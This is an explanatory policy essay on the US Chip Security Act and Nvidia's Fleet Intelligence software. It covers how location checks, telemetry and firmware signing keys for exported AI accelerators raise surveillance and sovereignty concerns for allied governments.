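# Why US allies might resist AI chip controls run from Washington

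## What the chip controls are and who would run them

Chip governance features are functions in a computer chip, its firmware or its supporting software that let someone other than the owner check or restrict the chip's use. Since 2025, members of the United States Congress have been trying to require these features in the advanced chips that American companies sell abroad, mainly to keep the chips from reaching China. The requirement would also apply to chips sold to buyers in Germany, Japan or Canada, so those countries' governments have to ask what Washington could learn about their computing through the features, and whether it could use them to stop it.

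### Accelerators, export controls and smuggling

The chips are accelerators, processors that carry out the enormous numbers of simultaneous calculations needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, sells the best-known ones, and its customers install them by the thousand in data centres. Only a few companies can manufacture such chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and the specialised memory they need is scarce. A country that cannot buy accelerators therefore has trouble making its own.

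American export policy relies on that difficulty. In 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences for sales of certain advanced chips to China. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports tighter controls, cites an estimate by former US official Chris McGuire that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, the Chinese maker, and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. The White House has since relaxed part of the policy. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if a quarter of the proceeds went to the United States. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, began to consider licences for chips of that class case by case. The change did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell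 chips.

Controls of this kind create a black market. Typically a buyer in a country where the sale is legal orders the chips, and someone then ships them on to China. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by a group that campaigns for it, gives an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. Any such figure is rough because smugglers hide their sales, but there is little dispute that the trade exists. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing his company's chips are reaching China illegally.

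An export licence binds the parties to a sale, but once the chips leave the first buyer's warehouse, officials in Washington have little except paperwork to show where they are. Proposed controls would therefore require the chip, or the company operating it, to keep supplying evidence of the chip's location after the sale.

### Keys, servers and legal authority

Evidence from a machine abroad is useful only if nobody can forge it, and digital signatures are the usual way to prevent forgery. A signer keeps a secret number, called the signing key, and publishes a second number that is mathematically related to it. The signer's software computes a signature from the signing key and a file. Anyone with the public number can then check that the signature was made with that key and that not one character of the file has changed since. The scheme is secure only if nobody can work out the signing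 key from the public number.

The manufacturer puts its public number into each accelerator chip at the factory, and the chip runs only firmware (the low-level software that starts and manages the hardware) whose signature passes a check against that number. The chip also holds a secret number of its own, which it uses to sign reports about itself for a distant server to verify. A signature shows where a file came from and that it is intact, but it doesn't guarantee that the file serves the chip's owner. A chip that accepts its maker's updates would also accept a properly signed update that slowed it down.

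A state that wants to control AI chips abroad can hold signing keys, servers and legal authority. Signing keys let the state, or a company under its orders, issue firmware and commands that the chips will accept. Servers receive the chips' reports and, in some designs, issue permissions that the chips need to run. Legal authority lets the state order whoever has the keys and servers to use them, even to disable the chips. A government with no key or server can still control the chips if the company that has both is subject to its law, as Nvidia is to American law. A key alone is less useful, because its holder still needs a channel, such as a routine update, to deliver signed commands. Someone with only a server can gather information from the chips but can't command them.

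This raises two objections, which people often confuse. The surveillance objection is that a feature reveals to a foreign government where a country's accelerators are, who has them, and perhaps how heavily they are used. The sovereignty objection is that a feature lets a foreign government decide whether those accelerators run at all. Either objection can apply without the other. A chip that responds to a timing signal from a server, and keeps working whatever the response, raises only the surveillance objection. A chip that never connects to a network but needs a newly signed licence file every year reveals almost nothing, yet its owner depends completely on the signer. Collecting coarser location data would therefore ease the surveillance objection but not the sovereignty objection.

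### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, with Illinois Democrat Bill Foster as co-lead. FDD Action (2026) lists S. 1705, led by Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, as its Senate companion, meaning a bill with the same or nearly the same text. AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation, has the original House wording in its entry *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). House drafters have since rewritten the bill several times, and the changes are directly relevant to both objections.

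The bill identifies chips by Export Control Classification Number, the Commerce Department's code for each category of controlled goods. Every version includes codes 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the June 2026 version offered for the House defence bill, narrows the scope to products for data centres and excludes ordinary central processors and network switches. Both the bill and the amendment cover the first export, re-export from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so a Dutch firm selling used accelerators to a Belgian firm or another Dutch one would fall under the rule.

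The original Chip Security Act bill defined a "chip security mechanism" as any software, firmware, hardware-enabled or physical security mechanism, and gave no examples. The June 2026 text adds some: periodic on-site audits or inventories, periodic attestations by a reliable company that it can account for all its chips, and location checks in which a landmark server, a machine at a known place, times the chip's replies. Commerce may also accept other methods that show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip. The term therefore covers inspections by people as well as technology in the chip. The blogger Laiba Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that one method is enough and that Commerce chooses which. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits give a smuggler time to move chips, and wants inspections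 at random or at very short notice. Such inspections would make the control more effective, but they would also mean unannounced visits to data centres in allied countries under an American statute.

The bill works in two stages. Commerce first imposes a basic requirement, then assesses whether to add further mechanisms. In between, the drafters changed a good deal:

| | Introduced, May 2025 | Draft substitute, July 2025 | Defence bill amendment, June 2026 |
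|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must verify | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory, on credible information of diversion or tampering | Compulsory, on the same grounds | At Commerce's option, when a mechanism fails to rule out diversion |
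| Further mechanisms | Commerce *must* require those it finds appropriate | Commerce *must* require them | Commerce *may* require them |
| Clause on kill switches and geofencing | None | Yes | Yes |
| Rules that vary by region or company | No provision | No provision | Allowed |

Under the original bill, a licence holder had to tell BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or the wrong hands, or that someone had tampered with it. Under the June 2026 wording, Commerce need not require reports at all, but if it does, a lack of proof is enough to trigger one. For example, if an accelerator in Munich stopped answering its landmark server and its operator did not fix the fault within a reasonable time, the case might have to be reported to BIS even with no sign of smuggling.

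Both the May 2025 and June 2026 texts of the Act would let the Secretary of Commerce verify the ownership and location of any covered chip abroad, in whatever manner the Secretary thinks appropriate, and keep a record of each chip's location and current end-user. The later text extends the duty to supply information for that record from licence holders to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security or distribution. The enforcement clause that grants these powers gives no access to what the chips are computing. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, maintains that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and that the Act permits no government surveillance. The enforcement clause does not support this account. Commerce might never build a register of every advanced accelerator in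 France, with the names of its users, but it would have the power to, and the surveillance objection is about such a register.

### Does the bill rule out kill switches?

A kill switch can stop a chip remotely, and geofencing makes a chip stop or slow down outside a set area. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia's slogan against both, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware," and replies that the Act explicitly forbids them. Critics fear that the second stage would allow them.

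The critics' reading fits the original text better. Although that version had no clause on kill switches, its second stage required Commerce to study "workload verification methods" and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and then to require any additional mechanisms it judged appropriate. The permitted purposes included any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary considered suitable. A feature that disables a smuggled chip modifies its functionality, and a chip built with that feature has it wherever the chip is used, including in allied countries such as South Korea. The critics' reading also fits S. 1705, because it is the companion to that bill.

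Supporters rely on a rule of construction in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed substitute dated 15 July 2025. Under this rule, nothing in the law may be read "to direct the Secretary" to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing. The June 2026 amendment keeps the rule and no longer includes the two study items on workloads and functionality or the open-ended reference to foreign policy objectives. Both the rule and the deletions favour the supporters' account of what the drafters intend.

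It still falls short of a ban, because not directing the Secretary to require kill switches leaves open whether the Secretary may choose to. The June 2026 text keeps a second stage in which Commerce examines "any other method" it thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and may then make enhanced mechanisms compulsory. A Secretary who wanted remote disablement could argue that it is such a method. An opponent would answer that Congress named kill switches to keep them out, and that the listed purposes of the second stage are mostly about detecting diversion. It is not clear who would settle the argument, because the amendment also applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies. A further clause preserves whatever powers Commerce already has under export-control law. The fairest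 reading is that the amended text requires no kill switch but leaves Commerce an arguable case for requiring one. A drafter could rule that out by writing that the Secretary "may not require" these mechanisms.

### How the bill treats allies

No House text exempts allied countries. The original opens with favorable language about sharing computing power with allies and partners, but its operative clause covers exports to any foreign country, as does the clause in the June 2026 text. The later text exempts only chips inside the United States, so an American company's accelerators at home would not be subject to a rule that applied to the same model of chip in Osaka.

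The June 2026 amendment lets Commerce set mechanisms that vary "by geographical region and by party", based on national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. Britain might need only an annual inventory, while a suspected transit country had to accept constant location checks. The regulations must also explain how the rules would work in countries with data localisation or privacy laws, and allow some flexibility there. These are real concessions, but Commerce could withdraw lighter treatment for a region or party as freely as it granted it. The Secretary must consult three other American departments and a range of companies and experts, but no clause gives allied governments a say.

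A company's nationality does matter. Under the July 2025 draft, only a firm headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, could satisfy the rule by certifying that it still had its chips. The June 2026 text extends this option to any entity the Secretary determines to be reliable. An American cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt would qualify through its ownership if it showed secure control of the chips, while a German competitor would first need a favourable decision from Washington. The July 2025 draft would also have authorised Commerce to use a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, against competing foreign chips. The June 2026 text does not expressly grant this power.

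In return, supporters promise allies easier access to chips. The CAIS Action Fund argues that without verification the United States must either block shipments to places where smuggling is likely or accept some smuggling. Under both House texts, Commerce would recommend looser export controls for countries whose chips carry the mechanisms. These recommendations to Congress would not be binding, although the mechanisms would be compulsory.

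### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Act is close to becoming law. Huizenga first tried to attach it to a defence bill in August 2025, with *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text by 42 votes to 0, according to Congress Docket's *Various Measures* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since said in an interview in *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

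Supporters of the controls are now trying to pass them as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, while MeriTalk reported that the Senate's was stalled. A week before the House vote, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that a Senate amendment would add the Chip Security Act and two companion bills. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls.

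On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signed off on adding all three. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the measures needed. Negotiators had not released the final text by the next day, so it was still unknown whether the kill-switch clause had survived or how much freedom Commerce would have to vary the rules. Nvidia has said it will require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out accelerators) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software. Foster told his interviewer that he plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, and the licence would be verified before the chip could connect.

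## What location checks and telemetry reveal

Supporters usually favour timing a chip's replies over the other methods that the Chip Security Act would accept, because timing needs no visit to the data centre and collects very little information. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which the company plans to make compulsory for some foreign customers, collects far more, so the surveillance objection is much stronger against it than against timing.

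### Timing a chip's reply

A location check estimates how far a chip is from a server by timing signals between them, which travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret that its maker stored in it and sends the result back. The server then checks the signature and records how long the exchange took.

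The signature is meant to stop a smuggler from using an ordinary computer near the landmark to answer quickly for a chip in another country. That computer lacks the chip's secret, so it would have to forward the challenge to the chip and wait for the signed reply, which would add a noticeable delay. The chip also couldn't sign its answers in advance, because it can't predict the challenges.

Because the signal travels out and back, the chip's distance from the server is at most half the round-trip time multiplied by the signal's speed. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a paper on locating rented chips, gives the formula as

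*r* = ½ρκ*c*

where *r* is the greatest possible distance, ρ is the round-trip time, *c* is the speed of light in a vacuum, and κ is the fraction of that speed at which signals travel through the network. For fibre κ is about two-thirds, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km.

If a landmark in Taipei receives a valid reply from a chip after 1 ms, the chip is no more than 100 km away. The nearest territory under Beijing's control, the islands around Pingtan in Fujian province, is roughly 170 km from Taipei, so the chip is not in mainland China. This holds even if a smuggler built a microwave link, which carries signals at almost the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. The radius would then be 150 km, still short of Pingtan. A 2 ms reply would not rule out mainland China, because a 200 km circle around Taipei includes Pingtan.

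A quick reply shows that a chip is near the server, because an operator can add delay to a signal but can't remove any. A slow reply shows only that the chip might be far away, since a chip in Taichung behind a congested network can take as long to reply as one in Shenzhen. Under the June 2026 text, a law-abiding operator with a bad connection could therefore end up in a report to BIS.

Using more landmark servers narrows down a chip's location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how several servers can each estimate their distance from the chip and combine the answers. The method in the paper on rented chips located an Nvidia B200 to within 79 km in a region with many landmarks, but an older V100 only to within 298 km, because the nearest honest landmark was farther away. The chip's response time also adds error. If a chip needs 5 ms to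 produce its signature, the server has to treat those 5 ms as possible travel time, which adds another 500 km to the possible distance, unless it knows the minimum response time for that model and can subtract it.

### Accuracy, cost and limits

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, compared timing with the alternatives in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). They judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Feldgoise said in an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that only timing and physical inspections met all four standards, and that the others, including GPS, video inspections and inventory software, were not secure enough. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted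 chips per dollar than timing did.

CSET describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial", which is more cautious than an earlier estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET has a somewhat different scheme in mind, in which inspectors, who are expensive, follow up the leads that timing produces.

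Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives CSET's figure for accuracy as about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, puts the median at about 60 miles and expects "near perfect country-level accuracy". That seems right for most borders, but not all. Only a narrow strait separates Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, and timing could not reliably show which side a chip was on. It could still show that the chip was not in China, which is the main fact needed to apply the Act.

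A server also can't time a chip in a crate or a warehouse, so diversion before installation may go unnoticed for a while. Even after installation, the chip's signature can be trusted only if the secret stored in the chip stays secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract it, after which a computer in Taipei could answer for a chip in Shenzhen without relaying the request there. They propose recognising each chip by small physical differences instead, and in small-scale tests they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. CSET concludes overall that timing would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that its shortcomings have had too little attention.

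Inspections have failed too, which partly explains the interest in timing-based checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators had already shipped the real servers to China and showed inspectors dummies with copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

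Whether chipmakers could run timing checks has been disputed since Congress took up the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the checks "potentially infeasible", which is hard to reconcile with the evidence. Engineers have demonstrated the technique on Nvidia's H100, and AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia has acknowledged that a system for sending limited telemetry, including location, would be technically feasible. Newsroom America reports Representative Foster's account that Nvidia's representatives responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put that in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it, so the account rests on Foster's word. The association also calls the checks "untested", which is fairer, because a demonstration on the H100 is weak evidence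 of how a worldwide system would cope with bad networks and determined smugglers.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence depends on an agent, a small program that the operator installs on each server containing accelerators. When Nvidia announced the general release in May 2026, it said the service monitors power use, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, hardware faults and the health of the links between chips. The service also checks which drivers and firmware each machine runs. The agent streams this telemetry to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, and the operator can view its machines on a dashboard, all together or by site.

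Fleet Intelligence also verifies each chip's identity and firmware, daily or on demand. The chip signs measurements of its own state, and an Nvidia server compares them with expected values, a procedure called remote attestation. The service offers this only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, can send telemetry through the service, but it can't verify their identity.

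Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can audit it, and they can save a sample of its output on their own machines to read. A ministry's engineers could confirm what leaves the building, but they could not follow the data further because the part of the system that stores and analyses them runs on Nvidia's side. Nvidia also plans to use some of the data for its own purposes, gathering anonymised fault signals from all its customers to predict failures.

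Nvidia says the Fleet Intelligence agent is read-only and does not change the server's configuration. The company's first description of the service, in December 2025, also said it could not modify the chips' settings or operation. As Nvidia describes it, Fleet Intelligence therefore raises the surveillance objection but not the sovereignty objection. An operator in Lyon that installed it would expose information about its machines without giving anyone the means to stop them.

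It is less clear how the service establishes location. Nvidia's May announcement refers to "compute zones", groups of machines that an operator has enrolled at the same site, but does not mention timing. The location could therefore be little more than the operator's declaration, which a smuggler would falsify. However, Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing timing checks that use its own servers as landmarks. If Nvidia adds these checks to Fleet Intelligence, one American company would make the chips, time their replies and hold the records.

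### From option to requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and presented it as a way to keep data centres running smoothly, without mentioning smuggling. It added that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

By the following autumn, the purpose of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software had changed. On 6 November 2026 Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* that computing providers in the region now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia cloud partners. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. It said that customers use the software to verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits", and that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre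 GPUs. Three days later Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the technology would help detect and prevent smuggling and that Nvidia was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the US government (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, relays Bloomberg's judgement that the overhaul departs from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. For allied customers, the overhaul also removes the best answer to the surveillance objection, which was that installing the agent was optional. The announcement makes no exception for close allies, so the requirement covers a neocloud in Paris or Osaka but not an American competitor.

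Companies may readily accept this monitoring. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server supplier with a regional hub in Malaysia, as saying that if promising to install the tool helped customers there get approval for chips, "by all means, we're going to do it". A firm that agrees because it might otherwise get no chips is weak evidence that its government would be content with the tool.

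Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement, listed the chips it covers, or explained what happens to an operator that refuses. Nvidia also hasn't said whether BIS will receive data outside audits. The most important open question for allies is whether an auditor could ask for more than the identity and location data mentioned in Nvidia's statement. The same service also holds power, temperature and utilisation readings, and Huang's promise to share information was broad enough to include them.

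### What utilisation data gives away

Even a chip's exact location doesn't show who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The two uses look the same from outside, and a timing check would give the same result for both. Operating data can distinguish some of these cases.

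Training a large model and answering users' questions with a finished one put different loads on a chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether ordinary readings are enough to tell them apart. They took nine measurements that Nvidia's standard management software provides, once a second:

- utilisation of the processor and of the memory, and the amount of memory in use
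- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- data sent and received over the connection to the rest of the server.

The telemetry came from 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU. The runs included training, the use of finished models, and unrelated jobs such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A statistical classifier then identified, with 98.2% accuracy, which runs were training, without access to any program, model or training data.

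Power draw alone can reveal much of this information. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports an experiment in which a probe measured the power of a single Nvidia H200 10 million times a second. Five-second recordings were enough to distinguish training, use of a finished model and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. No monitoring agent takes readings at anything like that rate, so the result is better evidence of what power draw can reveal than of what Nvidia could see today.

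Rahman and Tajdari's experiment is more relevant, because Fleet Intelligence also monitors several of their nine readings. Whoever holds the Fleet Intelligence data could probably tell in most cases whether a group of machines was training a model. Their accuracy would depend on how often the service stores its readings, because hourly averages would reveal less than a reading every second.

Such knowledge adds up. Suppose that a defence ministry runs 4,000 H100s in one data centre, and that for 90 days the telemetry shows the pattern of training. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. If the chips achieve 40% of that, a reasonable assumption for a well-run project, the total is

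4,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

An analyst would now know, without seeing the model, that the ministry had trained a large one, roughly how large the effort was, and the week it finished. A competitor with the same figures for a company would have a fair idea of its product schedule, and would know from a run of hardware faults or idle machines that the company was in trouble.

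"Workload verification", which the original Chip Security Act told Commerce to study, would go further in the same direction. The phrase could mean a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's, which sorts work into broad categories. It could also mean a signed record of the programs that a chip had run, which would reveal far more. The kinds of data compare as follows:

| Data | What the holder could learn | What would stay hidden |
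|---|---|---|
| Timing replies | Which chip answered, and roughly how far away it is | The building, the user and the work |
| Inventory and attestation | How many chips an operator has, of which models, with which firmware | The work |
| Utilisation, power and temperature | When the machines are busy, and probably whether they are training a model | The model, its data and users' questions |
| Workload verification | At least the category of work, and possibly the program | Depends on the design |

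### How well the surveillance objection stands up

The best-known statements of the objection in Washington come from trade associations. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) argued in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, shortly before the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered the bill, that a tracking mandate would give the impression that American government control was deepening. He added that even alluding to workload verification would make this worse, and that Chinese companies would advertise their own products as tracking-free. TechNet, another association of technology companies, warned that foreign governments might see remote checks as giving the United States continuing visibility into systems inside their borders, and might then require local alternatives or restrict American products.

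Both groups speak for companies that want to sell abroad with as few conditions as possible. ITI's members make the hardware, software and cloud services whose sales Flynn was defending, and both associations prefer better enforcement to new duties for chipmakers. They know their customers well and may be right about them, but their interest in the outcome is a reason to look for evidence beyond their word. They supply little evidence themselves, and neither names a government that has refused accelerators because of location checks. Flynn's examples concern software, such as countries replacing American systems with open-source ones.

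Flynn and TechNet also only predict how foreigners will react, without showing that Washington would learn anything harmful. Flynn calls the allies' worries about American technology "unfounded", and TechNet writes that the mere perception of visibility could cause a backlash even if nobody touched any user data. An allied government would want to know whether Washington would learn anything harmful before deciding how to react.

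Kit Conklin, in the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, describes timing as a way to confirm a chip's location without monitoring what its users do. Avellar and Grunewald rate timing as "not invasive", in contrast to on-site inspections. These supporters are right about a timing check on its own. The challenge and signature contain nothing about the work on the chip, and a radius of 30 km or more doesn't identify a building.

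American officials already know a good deal about exported chips. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, licence applications and export filings give BIS the quantities of chips and the names of end users. Operators in its Validated End User programme for data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. But BIS lacks a current picture of where chips are, because its general records add up shipments and don't follow the chips afterwards. A register fed by location checks would fill that gap. The change would be small for a commercial data centre in Rotterdam, but it could be serious for an intelligence agency that had bought its accelerators through a reseller to avoid attention.

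TechNet points out that sensitive sites often have no outside connection, so chips there can't answer a landmark server. The CAIS Action Fund says such sites could have periodic on-site audits instead. That would solve the technical problem, but these are the sites where a government would least like to admit an auditor who reports to Washington.

The supporters' case is weakest on what comes after location. Conklin concedes that location can't fully determine how a chip is used, and so wants it paired with "continuous monitoring" and with information about ownership, management and operational behaviour. Conklin also expects BIS to watch millions of data points a day and proposes that it monitor which foreign companies use the cloud services running on tracked chips. (Conklin is a senior vice-president at Exiger, a firm that sells supply-chain risk software, so commercial interest is not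 confined to one side.)

An allied government has good reason to take these passages seriously. Because location data is limited, some of the strongest supporters of location checks are already asking for more detailed data. Avellar and Grunewald's scheme has a milder form of the same tendency. An anomaly in the timing would trigger a video check or a visit, so the unintrusive method would regularly lead to intrusive ones.

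The June 2026 text dropped the workload verification that Flynn had complained about, but Nvidia's requirement has since introduced the collection of utilisation data without any act of Congress. The surveillance objection is therefore weak against a timing check that returns a yes or no, stronger against a central register of chips, and strongest against Fleet Intelligence telemetry if American officials can obtain it. ITI and TechNet criticised the government's mandate, and Flynn accepted that companies had valid commercial reasons to verify location. But a private mandate whose records go to BIS auditors may affect a foreign neocloud in much the same way as a government one.

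### Landmark servers run by the host country

An allied government could keep most of the data at home by running the landmark servers itself, since the location check works the same way whoever owns them. A German agency could time the responses of chips in German data centres, keep the measurements, and send Washington only a list of the chips that failed the check.

The scheme would need few servers, and in Europe its location estimates could be imprecise. Frankfurt is about 5,000 km from the nearest point in China. A reply within 30 ms puts a chip within 3,000 km of Frankfurt by fibre, or 4,500 km even at the full speed of light, and so excludes China. Replies from chips in Germany should arrive much faster than that. A 5 ms limit would also exclude Russia, whose Kaliningrad exclave is a little under 900 km from Frankfurt. Neither limit would require anyone outside Germany to know which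 city a chip is in. Taiwan has less margin for error, as the 2 ms reply in Taipei showed, and would need more landmark servers closer to its data centres. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

Washington would have to trust the host government's results, because the method works only with honest landmarks and a government that wanted to protect a local company could report a 4 ms reply that never happened. Two or three allied governments could reduce this risk by checking one another's results, without using an American server. At these distances, a server in Paris or Amsterdam can test a chip in Germany almost as well as a server in Frankfurt can. Physical inspections of a small random sample of chips would make collusion even riskier.

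As a compromise, CSET recommends that a trusted third party, certified by BIS, run the landmark and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Both sides might accept a European body in this role, though BIS could withdraw the certificate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another possible approach, in which systems regularly confirm that their neighbours are still present. An observer then learns that the machines are together, but not exactly where they are. To avoid detection, a smuggler would have to move the whole group, which is harder than moving one server but not impossible.

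The June 2026 text would allow but not require Commerce to accept arrangements of this kind. Host-run landmarks would also not affect Fleet Intelligence, which sends telemetry to Nvidia by a separate route. To deal with that, allies would need a version of the service that stores its data locally, or a binding limit on what an audit may examine. A German landmark would also still rely on certificates from Nvidia to check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

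## Signing keys and the power to switch chips off

The certificates that a German landmark server would need come from the system of keys that Nvidia uses to control which firmware its accelerators run. Chips on sale in 2026 have no known remote shutdown function. But Nvidia holds the key it would need to add one, so a promise that no kill switch exists today only partly answers the sovereignty objection.

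### From the root of trust to the firmware

All of a chip's security checks depend on its root of trust, a component that nobody can alter after manufacture. In Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, this is a small dedicated processor on the chip. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the processor starts as soon as the chip has power and runs its first program from read-only memory. It checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and starts it, and that piece then checks and starts the firmware that manages the whole chip. The firmware must carry Nvidia's own signature, according to the company's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

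These checks need no network connection, and nobody can interfere with them remotely. Nvidia exercised its power over them at the design stage, when it chose whose signatures the chip would accept. A government that buys 10,000 accelerators can't later add its own key or remove Nvidia's.

Nvidia's signing key gives its holder continuing power over the chip, which would accept a signed update that slowed or stopped it. Such an update would be easy to deliver, because a data centre usually installs new firmware when it installs a new driver, the software through which the rest of the computer uses the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the H100 by IBM Research and Ohio State University, found that Nvidia typically packs the chip's management firmware into the driver.

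The owner still decides when to install the driver. If Nvidia refused to supply a customer in Norway with any more firmware, the customer's machines would keep running the firmware they had, but they would miss security fixes and, in time, support for new software. Undoing an update can be harder than refusing one. The chips have rollback protection, a stored minimum version number that can only go up, so that an attacker can't reinstall old firmware with a known flaw. If an update that slowed the chip also raised the minimum, the owner could not go back to the previous version.

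The kernel documentation also describes a way to change a chip's settings without new firmware. The example settings include error correction and the links between chips, and none of them switches the chip off.

### What the attestation server can do

Each chip signs reports about itself with a key derived from its own secret key and measurements of its firmware. Five certificates connect a report to Nvidia: one for the signing key, one for the chip, two for intermediate levels, and Nvidia's root certificate.

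According to Gu and colleagues, a computer first checks the chain of certificates and queries an Nvidia server to find out whether the company has revoked any of them. It then compares the chip's measurements with the values that Nvidia publishes. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service can do all this in the company's cloud, and it returns a signed token that other software can rely on. According to the service's privacy notice, Nvidia collects IP addresses and each chip's unique identity.

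The operator of this server can fail a chip, revoke its certificate or decline to answer, but none of these actions stops the chip from computing. In ordinary use a chip needs no attestation. Attestation matters more in confidential mode, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that programs run in this mode only after attestation succeeds. According to Nvidia's release notes, however, the driver accepts work once the attestation software or the user sets a "GPU-Ready" bit, and Google Cloud gives its customers a one-line command for setting it after each reboot. If a certificate is revoked, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device and get a replacement, but the user could ignore this advice and keep working.

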